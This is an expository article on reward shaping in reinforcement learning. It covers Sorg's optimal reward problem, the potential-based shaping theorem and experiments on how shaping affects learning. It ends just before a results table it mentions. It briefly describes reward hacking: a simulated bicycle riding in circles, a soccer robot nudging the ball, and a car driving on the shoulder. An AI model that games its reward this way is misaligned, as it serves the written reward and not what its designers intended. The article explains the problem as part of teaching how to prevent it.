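# Policy-invariant reward shaping versus rewards that deliberately change what a bounded agent does

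## The designer's reward and the agent's reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent's designer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns those rewards. Designers often add rewards to the one that expresses their goal, usually because the original reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn much from it. This is called reward shaping. Some additions provably leave the best behaviour unchanged and affect only how the agent learns it. Others change what the agent aims for, and some researchers argue that this is sometimes better, because an agent with limited computing power, memory or time may do badly when it pursues the designer's goal directly.

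### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts on square 2 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and can step left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching square 5, 0.2 for reaching square 1, and 0 for every other step. The run ends when it reaches square 1 or square 5. The square the robot stands on is the state, and a step left or right is an action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, such as "always step right". The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three steps right from square 2 give rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, while one step left gives a return of 0.2. An optimal policy has the highest expected return under a given reward function ("expected"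 because most environments involve chance). In this corridor, the optimal policy is to always step right.

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For "always step right", the values of squares 2, 3 and 4 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Optimal values satisfy Bellman's equation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the optimal value of a state as the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. On square 3, a step right gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a step left gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the value is 0.9 and the best action is to step right.

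An agent that starts out knowing nothing about the corridor can learn by trial. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. After each step, from s to a new state s′ with reward r, the agent corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

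The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest entry for the new state. Suppose the table starts at zero and α is 0.1. The first time the robot steps from square 4 to square 5, the entry for "right on 4" rises to 0.1. The entry for "right on 3" stays at zero until the robot steps from 3 to 4 on a later run, and then rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The robot usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. With unlimited experience the table converges on the optimal values (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*), but in a short life it may stay far from them.

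An agent with a model, meaning an estimate of which state and reward follow each action, can instead plan before it moves. It builds a tree of the futures that follow from every possible sequence of actions, up to a fixed depth. It adds up the discounted rewards along each branch, takes the first step of the best one, and plans again from the new state. The tree grows quickly with depth. With two actions, a tree of depth 10 has 1,024 branches and a tree of depth 20 has more than a million. On square 2, a tree of depth three reaches the reward of 1, so the robot steps right. A tree of depth two reaches only the reward of 0.2 on the left, so the robot steps left and finishes with about a quarter of the return it could have had.

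### One function, two jobs

So far, the designer has judged the robot by the numbers 1 and 0.2, and the robot has used the same numbers to plan or learn what to do. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, separates these two uses. The objective reward is the function that expresses what the designer wants and that the designer uses to judge the agent. The internal reward is the function the agent learns or plans with. In standard practice, they are the same function.

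Sorg's example is a chess program that should win as often as possible. The direct reward function is positive for a win, negative for a loss, and zero otherwise. This is called a sparse reward. It comes only after dozens of moves, so a planner needs a lot of computation to reach it and a learner has trouble tracing it back to the moves that earned it. It might help to reward the program for taking the opponent's queen as well, because a capture comes earlier than checkmate and tends to go with winning, even though a win counts just as much without it. But if the reward for queens is large enough, the program may chase the queen into a lost position. A perfect player wouldn't benefit from the extra reward, so a designer adds it in the expectation that it will help this particular program more than it distracts it.

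Sorg argues that the reward function is a design decision like any other, because designers build the part that computes the reward along with everything else. The usual diagrams of reinforcement learning show rewards coming from the environment, which suggests that designers can't alter them, but an outside critic who hands out the right numbers rarely exists. In common practice, the agent's objective already differs from the designer's in a small way. Designers often train Q-learning agents on discounted return and then score them on the undiscounted total, because in many environments Q-learning needs discounting to converge. Singh and colleagues state that their discount factor is a setting of the agent and plays no part in judging it.

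This problem differs from that of a designer who writes down the wrong goal. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer rewards arrival and punishes crashes, then finds the car driving on the shoulder. Murphy calls such failures reward hacking: the agent maximises the reward as written, but the result is not what anyone wanted. Sorg assumes that the objective reward is right and asks only whether pursuing it directly works well for a given agent. The two problems still overlap, since an agent can exploit a flaw in an added reward as readily as one in the original.

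### Bounded agents

A bounded agent is one whose limits keep it from finding the best policy for its reward. Its planning depth may be limited, as with the tree of depth two. Limited sensing or memory may make it treat situations that call for different actions as the same state. Its model of the world may rest on false assumptions. In a large environment, a full table of values won't fit in memory, and the approximation that replaces it may be too coarse. The agent may also run out of data or reach the end of its lifetime before its learning converges.

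Faster hardware relaxes some of these limits, but arguably it can never remove them all. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that an environment necessarily has greater capacity than any agent running inside it, because the agent is part of the environment. That seems right about the world as a whole, but whether an agent counts as bounded depends on the task. A robot with a tree of depth three solves the corridor outright, however large the building around it.

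A different internal reward can help a bounded agent even if the agent maximises it poorly, because the designer only needs the resulting behaviour to score well on the objective reward. Sorg concedes that an agent that is poor at maximising the objective reward will generally be poor at maximising other rewards too. In the earlier example of the robot with a tree of depth two, the designer can replace the 0.2 on square 1 with −1 in the internal reward only. On square 2, the tree then contains −1 on the left and no reward on the right, so the robot steps right. On square 3, the tree reaches square 5, and the robot continues to the end. Under the original rewards, the robot now scores 0.81 instead of 0.2, although its planner still looks only two steps ahead.

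### The optimal reward problem

Sorg turns the choice of an internal reward into an optimisation problem, the optimal reward problem:

R* = arg max_{R ∈ 𝓡} E[ U(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

G is the agent with all its limits, and G(R) is that agent running on internal reward R. M is the environment, and M⟨G(R)⟩ is the probability distribution over histories produced when the agent acts in it. A history is a complete sequence of observations and actions, and h ∼ means that h is drawn from that distribution. U(h) is the objective return of h, which is the objective reward added up along the history, either as a discounted sum or as an average per step. E is the expected value over histories. 𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to consider, and arg max selects the one with the highest expected objective return, which is R*, the optimal internal reward. The internal reward enters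 the formula only through G(R), and the objective reward only through U.

Designers mostly look for R* by running the agent with many candidate rewards and keeping the one that scores highest. Singh and colleagues use an evolutionary version of the same formula, with an animal's reproductive fitness in place of U and an average over many possible environments in place of a single M. Sorg notes that averaging over environments doesn't materially change the formula, because a collection of environments can be treated as a single environment that begins by picking one of them at random.

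If the objective reward is among the candidates, the agent with the optimal internal reward achieves at least as much expected objective return as the same agent with the objective reward, because the maximum over a set can't be lower than the value at any of its members. This guarantee is weak. The gain may be zero, and the guarantee covers only the exact solution, while a real search usually finds an approximate one. It also ignores the computation needed for the search, which Sorg leaves to future work. Finally, it applies only to the agent and environment in the formula. The −1 that helps the robot with a tree of depth two makes no difference to one with a tree of depth three, which was already going right.

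### How much there is to gain

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measure the gain from an internal reward against the gap in performance between two agents. The first is the best agent that the designer's computational limits allow when it is given the objective reward. The second is the best of all possible mappings from histories to actions, regardless of how much computation it needs. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that in many environments a well-chosen internal reward makes the limited agent perform strictly better than the first, though never better than the second. They also conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a different reward, because it already maximises the objective return. A year later, Sorg's thesis treats this second claim as a consequence of the definitions, and it does follow from them.

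Their first experiment varies the limit. A simulated bird forages on a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The objective reward is 1 per worm. The bird plans with a model it learns as it goes, and from the worst position it needs a tree of depth 8 to reach a worm. Sorg and colleagues tried every depth from 0 to 9, and for each they searched for a good internal reward that combined eating with a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently from its current state. They then ran the bird with both rewards for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

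At depth 0 there is no planning, so both birds move at random and the reward makes no difference. At depth 8 and beyond, the objective reward already produces optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the bonus helps a great deal, because a bird with no worm inside its planning tree explores the corridors systematically instead of wandering. In some cases the bird with the internal reward did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps deeper on the objective reward. Sorg and colleagues designed this environment to expose the limit on planning depth, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about other tasks. They expect the overall pattern to hold for other kinds of limit, with no benefit at either extreme and the most somewhere in the middle.

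The agent's machine also limits its performance to a level below that of an unbounded agent. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded optimal when no other program that its machine can run would do better. An agent with an internal reward is one of those programs, so no choice of reward can make it better than the best of them, as Sorg accepts. Suppose a coin toss before each run decides which end of the corridor gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, and the robot, now starting on square 3, has no sensor that detects the difference. Walking straight to either end earns 0.45 on average, and no policy open to this robot earns more. If the robot already does that, no reward computed from its own observations can improve its performance, though a better sensor could. Internal rewards help only where the agent's search, planning or learning falls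 short of what its limits allow.

Below that ceiling, rewards can produce almost any behavior. For any policy, an internal reward of 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action will make a planner that looks one step ahead follow it exactly. But a designer who can write this reward down already knows the policy, and computing the reward takes machine time, which Sorg's thesis doesn't count. The useful rewards lie between this one and the bare objective. They give the agent a hint about how to behave and leave it to work out the rest.

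In the original corridor, stepping right was the optimal policy both before and after the designer put the −1 on square 1, but nothing guaranteed this. If the designer had confused the two ends and put the −1 on square 5, even a perfect planner would have walked left. Potential-based shaping rewards cannot cause this, because they provably leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a recent survey of reinforcement learning for language models, notes that every additional shaping component is one more surface the policy can exploit, which is a reason to want such a guarantee. But a bounded agent may never reach the optimal policy, in which case the guarantee concerns behaviour the designer will never see. Should designers insist that an added reward leave the optimal policy unchanged?

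## The bicycle that rode in circles: how policy-invariant shaping works

The argument for insisting on policy invariance goes back to a simulated bicycle at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the easier half of the problem, staying upright. At each time step the agent received the bicycle's lean, its first and second derivatives, the angle of the handlebars and how fast they were turning, and chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. The only reward signal was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds.

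A beginner falls all the time, so it can learn from a punishment for falling. Riding to a distant place is harder to teach because a beginner almost never gets there. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted the agent to balance and ride to a goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, gives the distance from the start to the goal as 1,000 metres. To help the agent learn this, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the goal.

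Klassen (2016) quotes their account of what happened in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away from it, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They wrote that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". On each lap, the bicycle earned reward while it headed towards the goal and then rode back without losing any. The learning algorithm had worked properly, and circling was a good way to earn the reward as written.

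Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to the goal, using one neural network for balance and another for steering. Their explanation of why it rode in circles also suggests penalizing the agent for riding away from the goal, but not how large the penalty should be.

In *Shaping*, lecture slides from Brown University, Parr (2024) describes a similar failure in robot soccer. The robot is meant to score goals, and the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Parr gives no measurements, so the example is more an illustration than a result. Parr warns that it is hard to correct this behavior by shrinking the added reward until goals outweigh it.

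### Two cells and a goal

A smaller example shows why. Cells A and B lie side by side, with a goal just beyond B. Reaching the goal earns 3 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. From A, the best policy is to walk straight to the goal, for a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step forward. Walking to the goal now returns 1 + 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 4.6. But an agent that steps back and forth between A and B forever collects 1, 0, 1, 0, …, for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Because this is more than 4.6, the best policy is now to shuttle between the cells forever.

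With any bonus below about 0.80, reaching the goal would still earn more than looping. But if γ were 0.99 instead of 0.9, that limit would drop to about 0.06, because later rewards would keep more of their value and an endless stream of small ones would add up to far more. To choose a safe bonus, the designer has to know which loops exist, how long they are and how their rewards compare with the goal's. Working this out in a large environment is almost as hard as solving the task.

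Potential-based shaping gets rid of the balancing act. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the objective reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let A have potential 0, B potential 1 and the goal potential 0. Stepping from A to B adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping back adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The round trip sums to 0, so shuttling forever earns nothing. The walk to the goal earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7, the same as before shaping.

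Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave out the γ in the formula and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With potentials of 0 and 1, a step forward then adds 1 to the reward and the step back subtracts 1, but the subtraction comes later and is discounted to 0.9, so each round trip gains 0.1. The agent still heads for the goal, because reaching it is worth 2.8 and shuttling forever is worth only 0.53. With potentials of 0 and 7, shuttling is worth 3.68 and the goal 3.4, so the agent rides in circles again.

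### The theorem

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this works in any Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For any function Φ of the state, the reward R + F has exactly the same optimal policies as R.

The proof takes only a few lines. Along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards sum to

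[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and the later terms, a pattern called telescoping. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless run, the first of these two terms shrinks to zero if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The shaping then contributes −Φ(s₀) in total, whatever the agent does.

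Since this holds for every run, it holds on average over the runs that any policy π produces:

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

Here V^π is the policy's value function under the objective reward, and V′^π is its value function with the shaping added. Action values shift by the same amount, so Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is subtracted from the value of every action in a state, the best action does not change.

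Klassen's slides reach the same result from Bellman's equation. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the optimal action values Q*, then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b ( Q*(s′, b) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is Bellman's equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of the optimal values. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal values for the shaped reward.

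The theorem covers all policies, though it is usually quoted as a statement about optimal ones. The shift is the same for good and bad policies, so it preserves their ranking and the gaps between them. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best on the shaped reward also falls 0.05 short on the objective reward. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. This partly answers the worry that a bounded agent never reaches the optimal policy, because the guarantee also covers the mediocre policies such an agent does reach, but it doesn't determine which of them the agent ends up with.

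Bahrpeyma corrects a common description of the theorem by pointing out that loops can earn shaping reward. If B had a potential of −1 instead of 1, a trip from B to A and back would earn 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and repeating it forever would earn 1. But walking from B to the goal would also earn an extra 1, because every policy that starts in B gains the same −Φ(B), so shaping gives looping no advantage over the alternatives.

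The potential can change while the agent learns. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko in which the added reward is γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s). Here Φₖ is the potential in use at step k. The sum still telescopes because each state's potential has the same value when the agent leaves as when it arrived. The cancellation fails if a program stores old experience and later recomputes only one of the two terms.

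### Where a run ends

In the proof, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero over an endless run. But many tasks end, and then the term stays in the sum. Its value depends on where and when the run ended, and therefore on what the agent did. Bahrpeyma credits a 2017 paper by Grześ with the usual remedy, which is to set the potential to zero at every terminal state (a state that ends the run). If a run stops after a fixed number of steps, the potential must also be zero at its last step.

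In the corridor of five squares, suppose the designer puts a potential of 1 on square 1, where the run ends, and 0 on every other square. Stepping left from square 2 now earns 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, against 0.81 for going right, so the optimal policy has changed. Giving both ends the same potential can also change it. With a potential of 4 on squares 1 and 5, going left earns 0.2 + 3.6 = 3.8, more than the 0.81 + 2.92 = 3.73 for going right, because the left end is nearer and its potential is discounted less.

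Setting the final potential to zero can seem perverse. If square 4 has a potential of 0.9, the final step into square 5 earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the robot receives almost nothing for reaching its goal. It already received the other 0.9 as shaping rewards on the way to square 4. Negative potentials have the opposite effect. For balancing a pole on a cart, Parr suggests a potential equal to minus the pole's angle from upright. When the pole falls and the run ends, the potential rises to zero, and the agent receives a positive shaping reward. This only cancels the negative shaping rewards it received as the pole tipped over.

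The rule also explains why a flat bonus per step is harmless in some tasks and not in others. In a task that never ends, a bonus of c per step adds c / (1 − γ) to every policy's return. It is a potential-based reward with a potential of −c / (1 − γ) in every state. In the corridor, the potential would have to be zero at both ends, so the final step would need a larger bonus than the others, which a flat bonus doesn't provide. With a bonus of 0.2 per step, pacing back and forth forever earns 2, while walking to square 5 earns 0.81 + 0.54 = 1.35.

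### Hints about actions

Designers often know more about actions than about states. A hint such as "step right on square 2" can be written as a potential Φ(s, a) over pairs of states and actions. The added reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The sum still telescopes, but to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. The argument for invariance fails because different actions in the same state can change the return by different amounts.

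The hint backfires. Let Φ be 1 for stepping right on square 2 and 0 for everything else. Under the policy of always stepping right, the shaped value of a step right on square 2 is 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, while the value of a step left is still 0.2, so an agent that picks the highest value goes left. Adding Φ(s, a) back when the agent chooses corrects this, because the agent then compares −0.19 + 1 = 0.81 with 0.2 and goes right. Bahrpeyma, drawing on work by Wiewiora and colleagues from 2003, states the general condition that advice that depends on actions has to be applied when the agent chooses an action, and not only in the reward.

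### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Conversely, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that if the designer can't assume anything about the environment, any reward change that isn't potential-based, other than multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, may make the agent's best policy a poor one for the original task.

Suppose an added reward gives 0.1 more for action a than for action b when both lead from the same state to the same next state. In an environment where a and b always lead to that next state and the objective reward for b is 0.05 higher, the objective favours b but the shaped reward favours a.

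The other case concerns loops, and Parr presents it without discounting. If the added rewards around a loop have a positive sum, the agent will keep circling in an environment where laps carry no penalty. If the sum is negative, the agent will refuse to go round when it should, in an environment where the objective gives a small reward for each lap. Only a sum of zero avoids both problems. When every loop sums to zero, the total added reward between two states is the same along every path. The total measured from a fixed starting state is then a potential function.

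In each case, someone picks the environment after seeing the bonus. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the original if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

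E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under the original reward. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value function. Optimal actions achieve it, and all other actions fall short by any amount the designer likes.

Replacing the 0.2 on square 1 of the corridor with −1 is one example. No potential function produces this change, which subtracts 1.2 from the reward for a single step and alters nothing else. It passes the test with Ψ equal to 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on squares 2, 3 and 4, and 0 at the ends. Each step right matches Ψ, and each step left falls short. But to check this, the designer needs to know the layout of the corridor and the rewards at both ends. If square 5 were worth only 0.1, the best policy from square 2 would be to go left, and the −1 would reverse that policy.

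Skalse and colleagues describe another change that requires the designer to know the environment's dynamics. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the designer can raise the reward for reaching one by 1 and lower the reward for reaching the other by 1. The action's expected reward and all the action values stay the same. If the probabilities turn out to be 60 and 40 per cent, the action's expected reward is off by 0.2.

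Most of these wider changes preserve only the top of the ranking. For example, an internal reward of 0 for every step right in the corridor and −0.01 for every step left passes the test, with Ψ equal to 0 everywhere. But a robot that steps left on square 2 loses 0.61 of objective reward and only 0.01 of internal reward. An agent that settles for nearly the best internal return may therefore do very badly on the designer's objective, which can't happen under potential-based shaping from the same starting state.

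Skalse and colleagues prove a related result about agents that make mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses actions at random, but is less likely to choose an action the more return it would lose by doing so. Potential-based shaping leaves such an agent's behaviour unchanged, and the only other reward changes that do so are those that keep each action's expected reward the same, and combinations of the two. This is some reassurance about imperfect agents, but the result assumes that the agent knows the exact value of every action and errs only in choosing. It therefore doesn't cover a planner with a short search tree, which has the wrong values to begin with.

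Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from a run's return, so it can change the ranking of individual runs that start in different states. Skalse and colleagues show that it preserves the ranking of complete runs when all starting states have the same potential.

### The grid-world experiments

Ng and colleagues tried the method on simulated grids. In the set-up Klassen describes, the agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner, and each step gives a reward of −1. An attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. There is no discounting.

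Ng and colleagues based the potential on an estimate of each square's optimal value. An attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so a square at distance d, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, should take about d / 0.8 attempts, which gives Φ₀(s) = −d / 0.8. On a 10 by 10 grid, the starting corner is 18 steps from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. A successful step towards the goal raises the potential by 1.25 and earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, while a step away earns −2.25. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore earns about −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 on average. A good potential should produce this result, since Klassen notes that a potential equal to the optimal value function makes the optimal shaped value zero in every state. They also tested 0.5Φ₀ as a less accurate guess.

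A harder version adds four numbered flags that the agent must collect in order before going to the goal, which makes five subgoals. The potential is Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. Subtracting 0.5 treats the agent as halfway to its next subgoal. The state has to record which flags the agent holds, because otherwise the potential wouldn't be a function of the state and the theorem wouldn't apply. The experiments also included Φ₁, a more finely tuned estimate.

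Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time. The tasks suited the method, since distance to the goal is a good guide on an open grid and the agent's designers could calculate it in advance. The experiments show that a well-guessed potential helps, which the theorem does not establish. For a Q-learner with a table, a potential works much like better starting values.

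### A wrong guess

Designers value the theorem mainly because it holds even when they guess the potentials badly. Suppose the corridor's designer confuses the two ends and gives squares 2, 3 and 4 the potentials 3, 2 and 1, with zero at both ends. On square 3, a step left adds 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 and a step right adds 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, so the immediate rewards favor the wrong direction. Over whole runs from square 2, though, going right returns 0.81 − 3 = −2.19, going left returns 0.2 − 3 = −2.8, and pacing forever returns −3. Going right is still best by 0.61, as before, whereas the same mistake with the −1 reversed the best policy.

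A designer can therefore take a potential from a rough rule of thumb, or from someone who barely knows the task, without checking it for loopholes. Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the objective reward, so if that reward can be hacked, the best policy will still exploit it. Parr concedes that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste the agent's exploration, but argues that the damage is limited because the optimal policy doesn't change. This argument depends on the agent having enough experience to recover.

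## A maze navigator with a limited view: same best policy, different learning

An agent with little experience may stop far short of the optimal policy, so its designer also needs to know how a potential affects learning. For Q-learning with a table, Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards learns exactly like one without them whose table starts at Φ.

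### Shaping as a starting guess

The proof compares two learners that go through the same experiences with the same learning rate. The first starts with some table Q and receives the shaping rewards. The second starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s, and receives only the objective reward. When both step from s to s′ and earn an objective reward of r, the first learner changes its entry by α times the error

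r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

and the second by α times

r + γ max_b [ Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, we can move it outside the maximum, which makes the two errors equal. The two entries therefore change by the same amount and stay Φ(s) apart, so the same argument applies at the next step.

The designer who confused the two ends of the corridor gave squares 2, 3 and 4 the potentials 3, 2 and 1. A learner with shaping rewards and a table of zeros steps left from square 3, earns 0.7, and raises its entry for left to 0.07. A learner without shaping, whose entries for square 3 start at 2, makes the same move and raises its entry for left to 2.07. After each learner steps right from square 3, their entries for right are −0.11 and 1.89. Both learners now rate left above right by 0.18.

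Most learners choose actions by comparing the entries for a state, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the choice. Wiewiora shows that this holds for the greedy rule (always take the action with the highest entry), the ε-greedy rule (the same, but with an occasional random action), and the softmax rule, which Boltzmann-rational agents follow. The result extends to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that use the next estimate to correct the current one. For small problems, Wiewiora advises setting the table's initial values instead of using shaping rewards.

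A potential therefore acts as prior knowledge that fades with learning. With α = 0.1, an entry's starting value keeps 35 per cent of its weight after ten updates and about half a per cent after fifty, although some of the guess also comes back through the entries for neighbouring states until those fade too. In the corridor with the ends confused, the unshaped learner's entry for "left on 2" starts at 3 and moves a tenth of the way towards 0.2 at each visit. It needs 15 visits to drop below 0.81, the true value of going right. This delay hardly affects a long-lived robot, but one with a life of a few dozen steps may spend most of them unlearning the designer's mistake.

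*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, because the two learners must see the same sequence of samples. This seems too harsh for learners that store their estimates in a table. Two such learners that start with the same preferences choose actions with the same probabilities, so they also produce the same experiences with the same probabilities. The objection is stronger for neural networks, where a designer can't set each estimate separately and correcting one estimate disturbs others. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, or for any rule that depends on the absolute size of the estimates.

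### The height of the guess

Starting values strongly affect a learner that has not yet found its goal. Wiewiora points out that if the values in its table start too low, the learner can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If they start too high, the number grows only polynomially, provided the environment involves no chance. High starting values make the learner explore, because each action it tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to an untried one. When the values start low, the learner keeps choosing the first action that does slightly better than estimated.

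*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives an example in which the same potential succeeds or fails depending on the starting table. The agent descends a tree, choosing left or right at each level, and a single leaf gives a reward of 1. With 20 levels, there are 524,288 leaves. Without shaping, a table of zeros stays at zero until the agent happens to reach the rewarding leaf, which takes exponentially many episodes (attempts from start to finish).

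Now let every state on the correct path between the top and the goal have a potential of 1, and every other state 0, with no discounting. The first correct turn earns 1 and any later wrong turn earns −1. If the agent's value table starts at zero, the value of a wrong turn drops below zero after one try while the untried alternative stays at zero, so the agent takes the correct turn next time. The number of episodes it needs then grows only in proportion to the number of levels. But if the table starts at −1, each wrong turn earns exactly the value already in the table, so the agent learns nothing from it and again needs exponentially many episodes.

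Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same sensitivity on a 25-by-25 grid. They used the optimal value function as the potential, which should be the best guidance a potential can give. The agent learned fast when the values in its table started at zero, but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

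Starting values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential by a constant instead. This works like a flat bonus per step. With γ = 0.95, lowering the potential of every non-terminal state by 20 adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step, which cancels a penalty of 1 per step in the objective reward. The shift that suits a sparse reward makes a step without progress look exactly as good as the starting estimates predict.

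The shift doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can make the agent strongly favor steps that end an episode. Terminal potentials have to stay at zero, so lowering the others by 20 adds 20 to the reward for any such step. In a grid task with a cost per step, some of Müller and Kudenko's training runs found the goal very quickly. Others got stuck returning to squares where an earlier episode had run out of time, because the final potential is also zero when an episode times out.

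They also tried shifts with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a penalty of 1 per step. The agent solved it reliably only with no shift or with the shift that cancels the penalty, and the latter gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, every shift that added to the reward kept performance close to zero. A designer who assumes the constant is harmless because it drops out of the theorem could easily pick one of these harmful shifts.

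### Crossing a line of lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested potential-based shaping on an agent with a limited view and no memory. The agent must cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, past a line of obstacles with a single opening. The obstacles are walls in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. The map changes every episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps.

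Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a library of small navigation problems. The agent sees only the 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 grid of squares in front of it and chooses each action from that view alone. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) explains that a maze with lava is much harder to learn than one with walls because episodes end early and rewards are rare, even though lava, unlike walls, doesn't block the view.

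The agent learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic that estimates the return. PPO makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic's estimate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials. One was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. They scaled both to −1 at the start and computed them from the full map, which the agent never saw. They did 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, ten for every combination of task, view and reward. Except for one follow-up experiment, they fixed the conditions, measures and main statistical tests before the runs began.

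The theorem concerns policies for an agent that can tell every state apart, which this agent can't. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the guarantee still holds, because the shaping rewards telescope along every path, regardless of what the agent sees. If an episode runs out of time, the remainder is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 0.04, times the largest potential. So the designer's ranking of the policies available to this agent hardly changes.

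Learning changed a lot. The table gives the area under the success curve, which is the success rate on test maps averaged over training.

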